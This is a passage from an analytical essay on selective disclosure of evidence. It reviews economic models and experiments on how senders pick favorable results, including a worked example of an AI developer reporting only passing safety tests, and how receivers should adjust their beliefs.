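Antić and Pei come to nearly the opposite conclusion about what senders publish. In their main model, each person passes evidence to a successor, but many of the findings also apply to a single sender with a random number of results. Suppose a sender has a first result with probability δ and, after each result, has another with probability δ. It then holds δ ÷ (1 − δ) results on average, which is nine if δ is 90%. The sender can show as many of them as it likes, and the receiver sees their grades but not the order in which they arrived.

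Think of all the sender's results laid out in order, with the published ones separated by runs of hidden ones. Some of these runs may be empty. There is always one more run than there are published results, so a sender that publishes another result also reveals another run. Hidden runs tend to be longer when the product is bad. Publishing one more result therefore multiplies the receiver's odds by

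L × [1 − δ(1 − b)] ÷ [1 − δ(1 − g)]

where L is the result's own likelihood ratio, and g and b are the chances that a good and a bad product get a result of the kind that senders publish. The fraction is always below 1, and it shrinks as δ grows.

In the graded example, an A has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and a B has one of 1.25. If senders published both and δ were 90%, each B would multiply the odds by 0.63, so a sender would do better to hide it. Senders with a fixed cutoff will publish Bs only if δ is at most 43%, which means they hold fewer than 0.8 results on average. If δ is higher, they publish only As. The table shows how sure the receiver should be that the product is good when senders publish all their As and nothing else.

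| As published | 1 result expected | 9 results expected | 49 results expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 27% | 20% |
| 1 | 72% | 39% | 23% |
| 2 | 90% | 52% | 25% |
| 3 | 97% | 65% | 28% |
| 5 | over 99% | 84% | 34% |
| 10 | over 99% | 99% | 51% |

A single A from a sender who probably has nine results should make the receiver less confident that the product is good, because a good product would usually have produced more As. If the sender probably has 49 results, it needs ten As to return the receiver to even odds. Three As make the receiver 97% confident if they come from a small tester, but only 28% confident if they come from a large one. Antić and Pei credit Rappoport (2025) with the more general result that a receiver judges a sender less favorably when they expect it to hold more information. Gao proves the equivalent for her model.

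Although each A is weaker evidence as δ rises, receivers do not end up worse informed, because senders hold more As and receivers become able to tell good products from bad by the number of As. Antić and Pei show that when senders use the least selective fixed cutoff available, the total amount the receiver learns rises steadily with δ.

### What the disagreement rests on

Gao's model and Antić and Pei's model both have many equilibria, and Gao uses a different rule from Antić and Pei to choose among them. The choice depends on what a receiver believes after seeing something that no sender would publish in equilibrium.

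Gao and Jiang adopt the truth-leaning rule that Hart, Kremer and Perry proposed in 2017. A sender reveals everything whenever no alternative is better for it, and a receiver who meets an unexpected disclosure assumes that it is complete. Gao obtains this outcome by assuming that senders have a very slight preference for honesty and that a very small fraction of them always reveal everything.

Antić and Pei instead require either that the receiver becomes more optimistic whenever a better result replaces a worse one, or that senders publish everything above some cutoff and nothing below it. They want to exclude equilibria in which senders publish Bs and hide As, which can otherwise exist if receivers treat any published A as a sign of many hidden Ds.

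The two approaches conflict over a sender whose only result is a B. Under the rule of publishing only As, with nine results expected, this sender stays silent and the receiver rates it at 27%. Truth-leaning requires the receiver to take a surprising disclosure as the sender's whole record, so publishing the B would raise the rating to 56%. The sender would therefore publish it, and the rule would no longer hold. Antić and Pei avoid this by letting the receiver suspect that a sender who unexpectedly publishes a B is hiding worse results.

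That suspicion seems reasonable when most senders have many results, and the assumption of completeness seems generous. But Antić and Pei's requirements do not settle everything. In the version with a single sender, their condition on the receiver's optimism still allows equilibria in which a sender with a particular number of As also publishes one B. Only the cutoff condition rules these out when δ is high. Publishing As is also not always most useful. If even good products rarely get an A, a receiver would learn more from senders who published only Bs.

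The disagreement matters less to a reader than it first appears. When results have a clear ranking, the receiver in Gao's model reaches the same judgments as one who sees only the best kind of result, and the decision maker in Dziuda's ignores the biased expert's concessions. A few reported failures are therefore poor evidence that a report is complete. A reader can learn more by comparing the number of top results with the number the sender could have produced.

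### Testing until the results look good

In the models so far, the sender does not choose N. In practice, a sender can often keep testing in private and stop when it has what it needs. Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic private experimentation*, studied a sender who runs tests one at a time, unobserved, and may hide bad results. They found that the sender can still persuade the decision maker by showing enough favorable results, provided the tests are precise enough, even though a bad product will eventually collect any number of As.

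The cost of testing can explain how a receiver can learn from As without knowing how many tests were run. Suppose that a sender knows whether its product is good, pays c for each test and gains V if it persuades the receiver, who demands k As. If each test gives an A with probability p, the sender needs k ÷ p tests on average. It will start testing only if the expected cost, c × k ÷ p, is less than V, so k must be less than p × V ÷ c. This limit is lower for a bad product because its p is lower. The receiver should therefore demand more As than the sender of a bad product would pay for, but no more than the sender of a good product would.

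| Cost of a test, as a share of V | Fewest As that deter a bad sender | Most As a good sender will collect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 4 |
| 1% | 11 | 45 |
| 0.1% | 101 | 450 |
| Free | No number is enough | No limit |

If each test costs 1% of the gain, the receiver can ask for eleven As. A good sender needs about 24 tests to get them, which costs 24% of what it stands to win. A bad sender would need 110 tests, which would cost more than it could win. The receiver can therefore be confident that a sender who shows eleven As is good, even knowing that the sender has probably hidden a dozen worse results.

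This means the receiver needs to know how much a test costs relative to what is at stake, rather than how many tests the sender ran. Misjudging the cost is as serious as misjudging the number. If tests become ten times cheaper and the receiver still asks for eleven As, a bad sender can collect them for 11% of the gain, and the eleven As no longer separate good senders from bad ones. If the receiver overreacts and asks for a hundred when a test still costs 1% of the gain, good senders give up as well. The clean separation in the table also depends on every sender knowing its own quality and facing the same cost, so a bad sender with unusually cheap tests would get through.

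Felgenhauer and Schulte show that if the sender can convey only a limited number of results, persuasion becomes impossible once the stakes are high enough. In the simplified version, a receiver who has room for only five As can deter a bad sender only if the gain is worth less than 50 tests. Above that, bad senders will also find five As, so nothing a sender could show would persuade the receiver.

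Tests with high pass rates narrow the receiver's choice. When the safety tests have pass rates of 80% and 40% and the cost is 1%, the receiver has to require between 41 and 80 passes. The upper limit is only about twice the lower one, whereas for As it is more than four times the lower one. A small error about the cost is therefore more likely to let bad senders through or drive good ones away.

### When the sender can design its own tests

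A sender may also choose how demanding each test is. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) gives the example of a professor who wants a raise. The dean thinks there is a 20% chance that the professor's research is good. She will give a small raise if her estimate rises to at least 40%, and a large one if it rises to at least 80%. The small raise is worth 1 to the professor and the large one 1.2.

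If the dean can see every test, the professor's best choice is a fairly easy test that good research always passes and bad research passes three times in eight. The professor passes half the time. After a pass, the dean's belief that the research is good rises to exactly 40%, and the professor gets a small raise.

This plan fails if the professor can run tests in private. After passing the easy test, the professor would be tempted to run a second test that settles the question. If the research proves good, the professor shows both results and gets the large raise. If it proves bad, the professor shows only the first result and hopes to keep the small raise. The dean can foresee this, so seeing only a pass on the easy test suggests that a second test went badly.

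The professor can avoid this problem by starting with a much harder test, which bad research passes only one time in sixteen. A pass brings the dean's belief that the research is good to 80% and earns the large raise immediately, so the professor gains nothing from another test. At these pass rates, the professor succeeds 25% of the time (Lou's draft says 40%, which appears to be a slip). The professor gets a raise half as often as with public testing, but four out of five raises now go to good research, up from two out of five.

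Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, found the same pattern more generally when the sender can reveal any number of results. Private testing makes persuasion less likely than public testing does and gives the receiver better information, at least in equilibria where neither side can be made better off without hurting the other. Decisions also improve as the sender's stakes rise, whereas high stakes prevented persuasion in Felgenhauer and Schulte's model, where the sender has limited space. The difference is plausible because a sender without that limit can answer stronger suspicion with stronger evidence.

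Dai and colleagues studied a sender who commits to one public test and may then run others in secret, as when a drug company registers a trial before approval and runs further trials afterward. Secret testing can hurt the sender only if the receiver is unsure how many extra tests the sender could run. The harm also depends on whether the sender could gain from a better result. In settings like the dean's, stronger evidence always brings a better response, so a sender whose public result earns the small raise has a reason to keep testing. The receiver's suspicion will then leave the sender worse off, for some beliefs about how many tests it could run. A sender whose public result already earns the best possible response, such as a prosecutor who needs only a conviction and has persuaded the judge, has no reason to keep testing, so the possibility of secret tests need not weaken the case.

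A receiver who sees through concealment may still not learn the truth. In *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024), the sender can investigate in secret and at no cost. If the sender can prove at least something that improves on the receiver's starting belief, the receiver works out everything the sender has discovered. The sender can then influence the decision only by choosing what not to find out. The receiver does best in this model when the only claim the sender can prove is that the truth is certainly favorable. An inconclusive good result is then worthless to the sender, so it has to investigate fully to have any chance of persuading the receiver.

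## What changes when the results concern different risks?

So far, every result has been evidence on the same question, such as whether a product is good. A developer's forty safety tests could likewise all measure one danger. They could also each test for a different danger, and then the missing results matter in a different way.

Hidden failures weaken the published passes as evidence when all the tests address one question. If each test addresses a different risk, five published passes may be completely reliable and still provide no evidence about the other thirty-five risks. To judge those, the reader needs to know how closely the risks are related and how likely it is that the developer tested for the ones it doesn't report.

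The sender can also choose to report on the questions that matter least. *When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012) describes firms that respond to pressure for environmental reporting by disclosing relatively harmless impacts, which makes them look open while masking their true performance. Work in Progress' *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016) describes a study that looked for firms disclosing many minor indicators but not the important ones. A reader who only counted indicators would rate such a firm highly. The study's results suggest that companies disclose this way less when civil society watches them closely.

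### Two risks and one published result

Suppose an AI model has a 50% chance of being safe with respect to cyberattacks and a 50% chance of being safe with respect to biological weapons. For each risk, one test settles whether the model is safe, and there is an 80% chance that the developer has run it. The developer publishes every good result and hides every bad one. It has published a result showing that the model is safe with respect to cyberattacks, and it has said nothing about biological weapons.

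If the two risks are independent, the published result leaves the estimated probability that the model is safe on biological weapons at 50%. The developer's silence about that risk then lowers the estimate to 17%. A developer with an unsafe model is always silent, while a developer with a safe one is silent only if it didn't run the test, which happens 20% of the time. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which lowers the odds that the model is safe from 1:1 to 1:5.

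Now suppose the risks are correlated, so that a model that is safe on one has an 80% chance of being safe on the other. The published result raises the estimate for biological weapons from 50% to 80%, and the silence then lowers it to 44%. This drop is 36 percentage points, compared with 33 in the independent case. In both cases silence multiplies the odds by 1 − θ, where θ is the chance that the developer ran the missing test, so correlation changes only the reader's odds before the silence is taken into account.

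The table shows the chance that the model is safe on the second risk when the sender reports a good result on the first and nothing about the second. In the last column, measures that reduce one risk tend to increase the other, so a model that is safe on one has only a 20% chance of being safe on the other.

| Chance that the developer ran the second test | Independent risks | Risks that go together | Risks that trade off |
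|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 11% |
| 80% | 17% | 44% | 5% |
| 95% | 5% | 17% | 1% |

A reader can make two separate mistakes: treating a good score on cyberattacks as a sign of general safety, and ignoring the silence about biological weapons. If the risks are independent and θ is 80%, someone who makes both mistakes will be 80% sure that the model is safe on biological weapons, but the right figure is 17%.

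If the developer publishes nothing, the estimate for each risk is still 17% when the risks are independent. When the risks are correlated, it falls to 8%, because silence about each risk also lowers the estimate for the other.

These figures assume that the developer could publish both results. If it ran both tests but can publish only one, and picks at random when both are good, the developer of a safe model will omit the second result half the time. The estimate is then 33% for independent risks and 67% for correlated ones. If the developer instead always publishes the cyberattack result when that one is good, the reader learns nothing from its silence about biological weapons. So the reader also needs to know how the developer chooses between two good results.

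### Punishing firms that show only the good half

The developer in the example hides bad results because it faces no penalty for doing so. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) studies what a firm does when it may be caught. It defines greenwash as disclosing good news about a company's environmental or social performance while withholding the bad, to create an overly positive image. In one of the paper's examples, a cruise company advertised its advanced wastewater treatment, which it had installed on 3 of its 26 ships. In another, a US government program let electric utilities report emissions cuts project by project. Participants reported reductions for 1995 to 2003, although their total emissions rose.

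Lyon and Maxwell's model uses Shin's set-up, with two activities in place of his projects. Each activity succeeds independently with probability r, and the manager knows each outcome with probability θ. They add an activist, who investigates if the firm reports one success and nothing else. If the activist finds that the manager was hiding a failure, the activist punishes the firm, for instance with a boycott. The activist does not punish a firm that reported one success because its manager knew nothing else, or a firm that reported nothing.

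The only firm with a difficult decision is one that knows of one success and one failure. Let a success be worth 1 and a failure 0. If investors expect such firms to report only the success, Shin's formula for an unreported project gives the value they put on each unreported activity, q. The firm's options are then worth the following:

- 1 if it reports both outcomes
- 1 + q − η if it reports only the success, where η is the punishment multiplied by the chance of suffering it
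- 2q if it stays silent

The table compares two firms whose managers each have a 60% chance of knowing any given outcome.

| What the firm reports | r = 40% | r = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the success, with no punishment | 1.21 | 1.62 |
| Nothing | 0.42 | 1.23 |

Without punishment, both firms report only the success. As the expected punishment grows, reporting only the success loses value and each firm turns to its next best option. The firm with the poor outlook reports both outcomes, because investors would take its silence as a sign of two failures. The firm with the good outlook stays silent. Investors already expect it to succeed and find it plausible that its manager hasn't learned the outcomes yet, so they value it more with two unreported activities than with one success and one failure.

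Each firm switches gradually as the expected punishment rises. The first sometimes reports both outcomes once the punishment exceeds 0.21, and always does from 0.40. The second sometimes stays silent from 0.38, and always does from 0.64. Lyon and Maxwell show that under a strong enough threat, firms with r below 1/(2 − θ), which is 71% here, disclose everything and firms above it disclose nothing.

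When the threat of punishment is moderate, firms with a middling r keep greenwashing. At an expected punishment of 0.3, firms with an r between 52% and 85% always report only their success. A firm below 30% reports both outcomes, since hiding a failure gains it little when investors expected one anyway. A firm above 95% says nothing, since investors already expected a success and reporting it is not worth the risk. Firms between these ranges vary what they do.

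Lyon and Maxwell conclude that a campaign against greenwash may lead promising firms to "clam up", and that this reduces the information the public receives. Whether the public learns less depends on what it wants to know. Once the 80% firm stays silent when its record is mixed, investors can trust a report of a single success, because no firm with a hidden failure makes one. With the numbers above, the average squared error in their estimate of the firm's overall record, measured against what the manager knows, falls by 44%. The error in their estimates of each activity rises by about 3%. The silence therefore helps an investor who cares about the total, but not a neighbor who cares about one factory.

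The threat of punishment also means that how well a firm performs no longer reliably predicts how much it publishes. Under a strong threat, a firm with an r of 71% publishes 1.00 outcomes on average, while a firm with an r of 72% publishes only 0.72. Lyon and Maxwell offer this as a reason some earlier studies found that cleaner firms disclose more and others found the opposite.

Punishment works better on firms known to be well informed. If θ rises above 75%, the 80% firm falls below the dividing line, and a strong threat of punishment makes it report both outcomes instead of neither. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for public policies that encourage environmental management systems, which track a company's impacts. In their model, no firm would adopt such a system voluntarily, because a manager with a failure to hide wants investors to believe that he may not know about it.

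The cited evidence mostly concerns firms that disclosed more under pressure. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, for example, large oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental issues. The evidence for silence is weaker, consisting mainly of interviews in which managers said they avoided publicizing their good works for fear of looking self-serving. The model also treats the activist's behavior as fixed. An activist who also punished well-informed firms for silence would remove much of their reason to stay quiet.

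### Why a sender might reveal a bad attribute

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a firm that shows one outcome always shows the success. In *Selected Facts*, Antić and Chakraborty (2024) study a sender who must reveal a fixed number of attributes and wants a favorable yes-or-no decision. As Antić and Pei summarize the finding, the attributes this sender reveals are typically not the highest ones.

One of the paper's examples concerns a bill that may help or hurt each of three citizens. A politician knows who would gain and always wants the bill to pass, but can prove the effect on only one citizen. The receiver wants the bill to pass only if it helps at least two. If it passes, she gains 2 when it helps all three and 1 when it helps two, and she loses 1 when it helps only one and 2 when it helps none. The chance that the bill helps everyone is one in six, as is the chance that it helps no one.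 Each of the six mixed cases has a chance of one in nine.

A natural strategy for the politician is to point to a citizen who gains whenever there is one. The receiver would then pass the bill if she saw a citizen who gains. If she saw one who loses, she would know that the bill hurts everyone and reject it. The bill would pass five times in six.

The politician can do better by sometimes showing a loser when the bill is good:

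- If the bill helps one citizen, the politician shows the one who gains.
- If it helps two, the politician shows the one who loses.
- If it helps all three or none, the politician picks a citizen at random.

A receiver who sees a loser now thinks the bill is twice as likely to help the other two citizens as to help nobody. She gains 1 in the first case and loses 2 in the second, so on average she breaks even and is willing to pass the bill. When she sees a winner, that citizen is twice as likely to be the only winner as to be one of three, and she again breaks even, so the bill always passes. Oddly, a majority gains two times in three when the politician shows a loser, but only one time in three when the politician shows a winner.

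When a bill hurts everyone, the only evidence the politician can show is that it hurts someone. The politician therefore reveals the same fact about some good bills, so that the receiver can't tell the two apart. Antić and Chakraborty prove that a sender can get its way every time only if there are enough good cases to match with all the cases the receiver would want to reject. If the politician had to prove the effect on two citizens, this strategy would fail, because no bill that helps a majority hurts two people.

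The yes-or-no decision matters too. In the graded examples, a better impression always benefited the sender, so it showed its best results. The politician gains nothing from making the receiver more enthusiastic than she needs to be, and can use the surplus support for good bills to get bad ones passed. The paper assumes the sender can commit to a reporting rule before learning the facts, but this example doesn't need that assumption. Every report gets the bill passed, so the politician never has a reason to break the rule.

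The receiver's best defense in problems of this kind is to name in advance which attributes the sender must report. The receiver gains nothing on average when the politician chooses which citizen to report on. If the receiver insists on hearing about the first citizen, whatever the news, her expected gain is 0.44, compared with 0.67 if she knew everything.

### An experiment with one number or two

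These models assume that readers notice what a sender leaves out. An omission might be easier to notice when one result is shown beside an empty space. Farina and Leccese (2025) tested this idea in *Hiding a Flaw?* with 120 students at the University of Maryland, half of them senders and half receivers.

In the first version of the game, the sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to the receiver or sent no message. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. In the second version, the sender had two independent numbers and could show both, one or neither, and the receiver guessed each number. Sixty students played each version for 50 rounds, with a new random partner each time and no feedback. In the last 20 rounds, the researchers also paid them to state what they believed about the hidden numbers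 or the other side's guesses.

In theory, a sender who shows only one of two numbers must be hiding a 1. The table shows how often senders disclosed each number.

| Secret number | One number | Two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 15.7% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 51.2% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 76.9% |
| 4 | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| 5 | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| All | 57.2% | 65.0% |

Senders with two numbers disclosed more bad news. The disclosure rate for 1s and 2s together doubled from 16.5% to 33.4%, while the rates for higher numbers did not change significantly. But senders showed only one of their two numbers in 37% of rounds, and in about half of those rounds the hidden number was higher than 1.

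Senders' stated beliefs suggest why they became more open. They expected receivers to guess 1.97 on average if they showed neither number, but only 1.75 if they showed one and hid the other, because they thought the empty space would look suspicious.

Receivers were less skeptical in the two-number game, where they guessed 2.58 on average for a hidden number, than in the one-number game, where they guessed 2.25. Their stated beliefs did not differ significantly between seeing one number and seeing none. A number drawn at random averages 3, but the hidden numbers averaged 1.79 in the first game and about 1.87 in the second. Receivers therefore lowered their guesses from 3 by roughly 60% of the amount they should have in the first game and by less than 40% in the second. Farina and Leccese conclude that receivers treated the two disclosure decisions as unrelated, even though the same person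 had made both.

The senders' caution cost them money. A sender who hid a 2 could expect a guess of about 2.6, yet senders with two numbers revealed half of their 2s. Because no one received feedback, they could not find out that they were overestimating their readers.

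## Do people correct for selection in experiments?

In Farina and Leccese's game, a sender could hide a number but had no other number to show in its place. Farina and colleagues gave senders spare results in a larger experiment with 414 undergraduates from Columbia University and New York University. It tested the theory of the best K results out of a known N, using the same grades as the earlier examples.

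Each round starts with an urn that is equally likely to be red or yellow. Its balls are lettered A to D, in the same proportions as a good product's grades if the urn is red and a bad product's grades if it is yellow. The computer draws N balls. The sender sees the urn's color and all N letters, and shows the receiver up to K of the balls. The receiver then guesses the probability that the urn is red. Senders earn more for a higher guess, whatever the color, and receivers earn more for an accurate one.

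The game had six versions, with K set at 1 or 3 and N at K, 10 or 50. Each student played one version for 30 rounds, in the same role throughout and with a randomly drawn partner each round. Both sides knew N and K. After every round they also saw the urn's color, all the sender's balls, the guess and the payoffs, which is far more than a reader of a company's results usually learns. The results below come from the last 15 rounds, after the students had had time to learn.

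### Selection takes the place of concealment

The table shows how many of the K available slots senders filled, and the average grade of what they showed. An A counts as 4, and a D or an empty slot counts as 1. A sender who showed K balls at random would average 2.50.

| | N = K | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slots filled, K = 1 | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Slots filled, K = 3 | 63% | 95% | 97% |
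| Average grade, K = 1 | 2.31 | 3.63 | 3.61 |
| Average grade, K = 3 | 2.27 | 3.24 | 3.54 |

Senders with a single ball hid it a third of the time. Some of this fits the theory, because a receiver who treats silence as a D gives the sender no reason to show a D. But hiding every D and nothing else would have left only 22% of the slots empty, so senders were also hiding better grades.

Once senders had ten balls, concealment almost disappeared, so a receiver looking for gaps would have found almost none. Yet the evidence was much more slanted than before. The average grade rose by more than a point when K was 1 and by about a point when K was 3.

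Most senders played close to the theory. Fifty-six percent of them showed exactly their best balls (or left out only Ds) in at least 80% of the rounds, and 24% did so in every round. Still, the average grade was below the prediction in all six versions. With fifty balls and one slot, almost every sender had an A to show, so the average should have been 4.00.

### Senders who would rather not mislead

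Farina and colleagues measured how far each sender's choices fell below the best available grades, separately for red and yellow urns, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the senders into three groups. The largest group played much as the theory predicts. A smaller group, which Farina and colleagues call deception-averse, showed its best balls when the urn was red but often its worst when the urn was yellow. No one in this game can lie, since every ball is real, but showing three As from a yellow urn would mislead the receiver, and these students avoided that. The third group varied from version to version and has no single interpretation.

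Deception-averse senders made up 9% of senders when K was 3 and N was 10, and 17% when N was 50. With ten balls, they earned an average of 32 points a round, while senders who followed the theory earned 60. With fifty balls, the averages were 51 and 65.

These senders are the main reason that students conveyed more than the theory predicts. Farina and colleagues calculated how much an ideal receiver who knew how senders in that version behaved could have learned. With one slot and fifty balls, the theory predicts a correlation of only 0.06 between the truth and this receiver's guess, because nearly everyone should show an A. The actual correlation was 0.38. Senders who show a D from a yellow urn, when they could easily have shown an A, reveal the urn's color.

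Earlier disclosure experiments usually found that senders convey too little. In most of them the theory predicts full disclosure, so any departure from it can only be too little communication. Experiments on "cheap talk", in which messages cost nothing and don't have to be true, tend to find the opposite, with senders more honest than their interests would suggest. Both tendencies appear in this experiment, where some students hid poor grades they could have shown and others declined to show good grades that would have misled.

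### How far receivers corrected

After seeing a single A, receivers put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average if the sender had one ball and at 64% if the sender had fifty. The first figure matches the theory exactly, but the second is too high, since the theory gives 50%.

The theoretical figure overstates the error, however, because it is calculated as if every sender showed the best ball. If every sender showed an A except for a quarter of those with a yellow urn, who showed a D, the average grade would be 3.63 and the ideal receiver's correlation 0.38, both very close to what Farina and colleagues observed. The right guess after an A would then be 57%, so receivers would have overshot by 7 points instead of 14.

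Farina and colleagues make the same allowance by comparing each guess with the best guess given how senders actually behaved. The next table uses their estimates for displays with the same average grade. It shows how many percentage points a receiver's guess should have fallen when the sender held more than K balls, and how many points it actually fell.

| | Fall needed | Actual fall | Share corrected |
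|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1, N = 10 | 29 | 19 | 64% |
| K = 1, N = 50 | 26 | 17 | 66% |
| K = 3, N = 10 | 31 | 25 | 80% |
| K = 3, N = 50 | 43 | 28 | 65% |

Receivers understood that the same grades mean less when they come from a larger pool, and they made roughly two thirds of the correction or a little more. They also responded to K, the number of balls shown, but too weakly. At N = 10, three balls with a given average grade are more reassuring than one ball with that grade, and guesses should have been 18 points higher for three balls but were only 8 points higher.

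Receivers' remaining optimism depended on what they saw. When K and N were both 1, they overestimated by 5 points after seeing a ball and by 10 after seeing nothing. When both were 3, they guessed slightly too low after seeing all three balls, though the difference could be due to chance, and 15 points too high after seeing none. When the balls shown were picked from a larger pool, errors were 10 to 12 points, except at K = 3 and N = 10, where the error was about 5.

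A selected display therefore misled receivers about as much as silence did. The total damage from selection was greater because it was everywhere. At K = N = 1 receivers met silence in about a third of rounds, but with ten or fifty balls nearly every display came from a larger pool. Averaged over all displays, the overestimates were as follows, in percentage points:

| | N = K | N = 10 | N = 50 |
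|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 6.6 | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| K = 3 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 12.1 |

### What receivers learned

A receiver can be too optimistic on average and still tell red urns from yellow ones, so informativeness has to be measured separately. The predictions in this table differ slightly from the earlier ones because Farina and colleagues calculated them for the balls the computer actually drew.

| | Predicted | Available to an ideal receiver | Learned by real receivers |
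|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1, N = 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| K = 1, N = 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| K = 1, N = 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| K = 3, N = 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| K = 3, N = 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| K = 3, N = 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

In theory, moderate selection helps receivers, who should learn more from three balls when the sender picks them from ten than when the sender has only three. Senders did convey more when they picked from ten (0.82, compared with 0.73), but receivers missed most of this gain. What they learned rose from 0.59 to 0.62, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

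With fifty balls, receivers learned only 0.15, less than half of what was available and less than the theory predicts even for wholly selective senders. With that many balls, three slots were no better than one. The honest minority had put useful information into the displays, but receivers learned little from it because they expected less selection and less honesty than there was.

### Two kinds of reader

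Farina and colleagues find that a mixture of two types of receiver reproduces the pattern of errors. Sophisticated receivers reason as the theory assumes, while naive ones treat the displayed balls as random draws and infer nothing from the balls the sender doesn't show. The proportions of the two types stay the same in all six versions of the experiment.

The average guesses give a rough estimate of the share of receivers who are naive. A naive receiver who sees an A guesses 82% whether the sender had one ball or fifty. If sophisticated receivers guess 50% at N = 50, an average of 64% implies that about 44% of receivers are naive. If they guess 57%, to allow for scrupulous senders, the share drops to about 28%. After silence at K = N = 1, a naive receiver guesses 50%, and a sophisticated one, who takes silence for a D, guesses 18%. An average overestimate of 10 points then implies that about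 31% are naive. These estimates are roughly similar, which is some support for a common cause of the errors after an A and after silence.

Averages can't establish that there are two kinds of reader, though, because the same 64% would result if everyone corrected part of the way. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) looked at individual answers from an experiment at the University of Bonn that had no self-interested sender.

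Enke's participants estimated the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computerized source then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed. If there were fewer than three of these, it added others to make three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

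In one task the six numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90. A participant who saw 150 first and guessed "above" would see the 110, 150 and 110, but not the 50 or the 90. The four visible numbers average 130. Someone who remembers that the two missing numbers must be below 100, and so are 70 on average, gets 110. The median answer was 120. In a control group, which saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, the median answer was 110.

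Selection neglect means treating selected results as a random sample. On a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 means ignoring the hidden numbers completely, participants who saw selected numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group, depending on the statistical method. But few individuals consistently made a partial correction. Enke could identify a stable approach for about half of the participants who faced selection, and 87% of those either corrected fully or not at all. This is close to the mixture that Farina and colleagues propose, although many of the other participants answered too erratically to classify.

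Most participants who neglected selection did not seem to have tried to correct for it. Enke concludes that for many participants the missing numbers never came to mind. In one variation, Enke removed the selection problem by showing four random numbers and hiding four others, and many people still averaged only what they saw. In another, any hidden number had to be a 70 for participants whose first guess was high, so the hidden numbers were equally easy for all of them to work out. They neglected selection more when the high numbers on display were awkward, such as 104 and 136, than when they were all 130. An on-screen reminder to think about the numbers they could not see cut neglect by about half.

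### When the receiver has to say yes or no

*An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2023) compared decisions based on selected and unselected evidence, using a simplified version of the Milan and Copenhagen model. The design and numbers here come from the 2019 working paper, which reports an experiment in Montreal with 18 pairs of senders and receivers, and another 18 receivers who played against a computer.

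A project consists of two bins, each equally likely to hold 50 red balls or 50 blue ones. The project is worth one point per red ball, for a total of 0, 50 or 100. The sender chooses which bin to open in front of the receiver, who can then accept the project at a cost of 10, 40 or 70 points, or refuse it. The sender always wants the receiver to accept. For the first 30 rounds, senders chose without knowing the color of either bin. For the next 30, they learned the color of one bin before choosing, so they could open it if it was red and try the other if it was blue. They followed this strategy 84% of the time.

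If the sender chose blindly, a red bin means the project is worth 75 points on average, and a blue one means 25. If the sender chose selectively, a red bin means only that at least one bin is red. Both bins are red in one of the three equally likely cases that remain, so the project is worth 67 points on average. A blue bin means both bins are blue and the project is worth nothing.

A receiver with a cost of 70 should therefore accept after a red bin only if the sender chose blindly. The same is true of a receiver with a cost of 10 after a blue bin. The table shows how often receivers accepted.

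| What the receiver saw | Right decision | Human sender | Computer sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bin chosen blindly, cost 70 | Accept | 51% | 65% |
| Red bin chosen selectively, cost 70 | Refuse | 46% | 46% |
| Blue bin chosen blindly, cost 10 | Accept | 60% | 88% |
| Blue bin chosen selectively, cost 10 | Refuse | 43% | 37% |

Acceptance fell in every comparison, but much less than it should have. Part of this was reasonable when the senders were human, because they sometimes lapsed. If they departed from the selective strategy at random 16% of the time, a project showing a blue bin was still worth about 12 points, so it made sense to accept it at a cost of 10. Receivers who faced the computer had no such reason to accept, since it always chose selectively, yet they accepted a worthless project 37% of the time.

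Weak skepticism changes who gains from selection. At a cost of 70, the ability to choose should hurt the sender, because acceptance should drop from half of all projects to none. At the acceptance rates in the table, it rose from about 29% to about 34% for human senders, since red bins appeared more often and receivers hardly discounted them. Degan and colleagues conclude that receivers do not allow enough for selection. They also confirm that selection can benefit the receiver. At a cost of 40, the receiver wants any project with at least one red bin, and a selective sender will show a red bin for nearly all such projects.

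The experiment is small, and every group played the blind version first, so the comparison also reflects 30 rounds of practice. Practice should have made receivers better at the second version, so it is unlikely to explain their weak response.

### Silence and feedback

Receivers behave similarly in experiments on silence alone. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game in which senders disclosed favorable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average, unlike those of Farina and Leccese's senders.

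The evidence on whether feedback fixes the problem is mixed. Farina and colleagues report that receivers became more skeptical over the 30 rounds in many versions of the experiment, but the optimism described above remained after at least 15 rounds of practice. Enke gave one group feedback on six tasks before the main ones and found no improvement.

The kind of feedback may explain the difference. The students in New York saw every ball the sender had held, so they could see in each round what selection had removed. Enke's participants learned the true average and what their answer would have earned, but could only infer what had been missing. A customer who buys a disappointing product is like Enke's participants, and so may not learn from experience why the published results looked so good.

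### What a duty to show results would change

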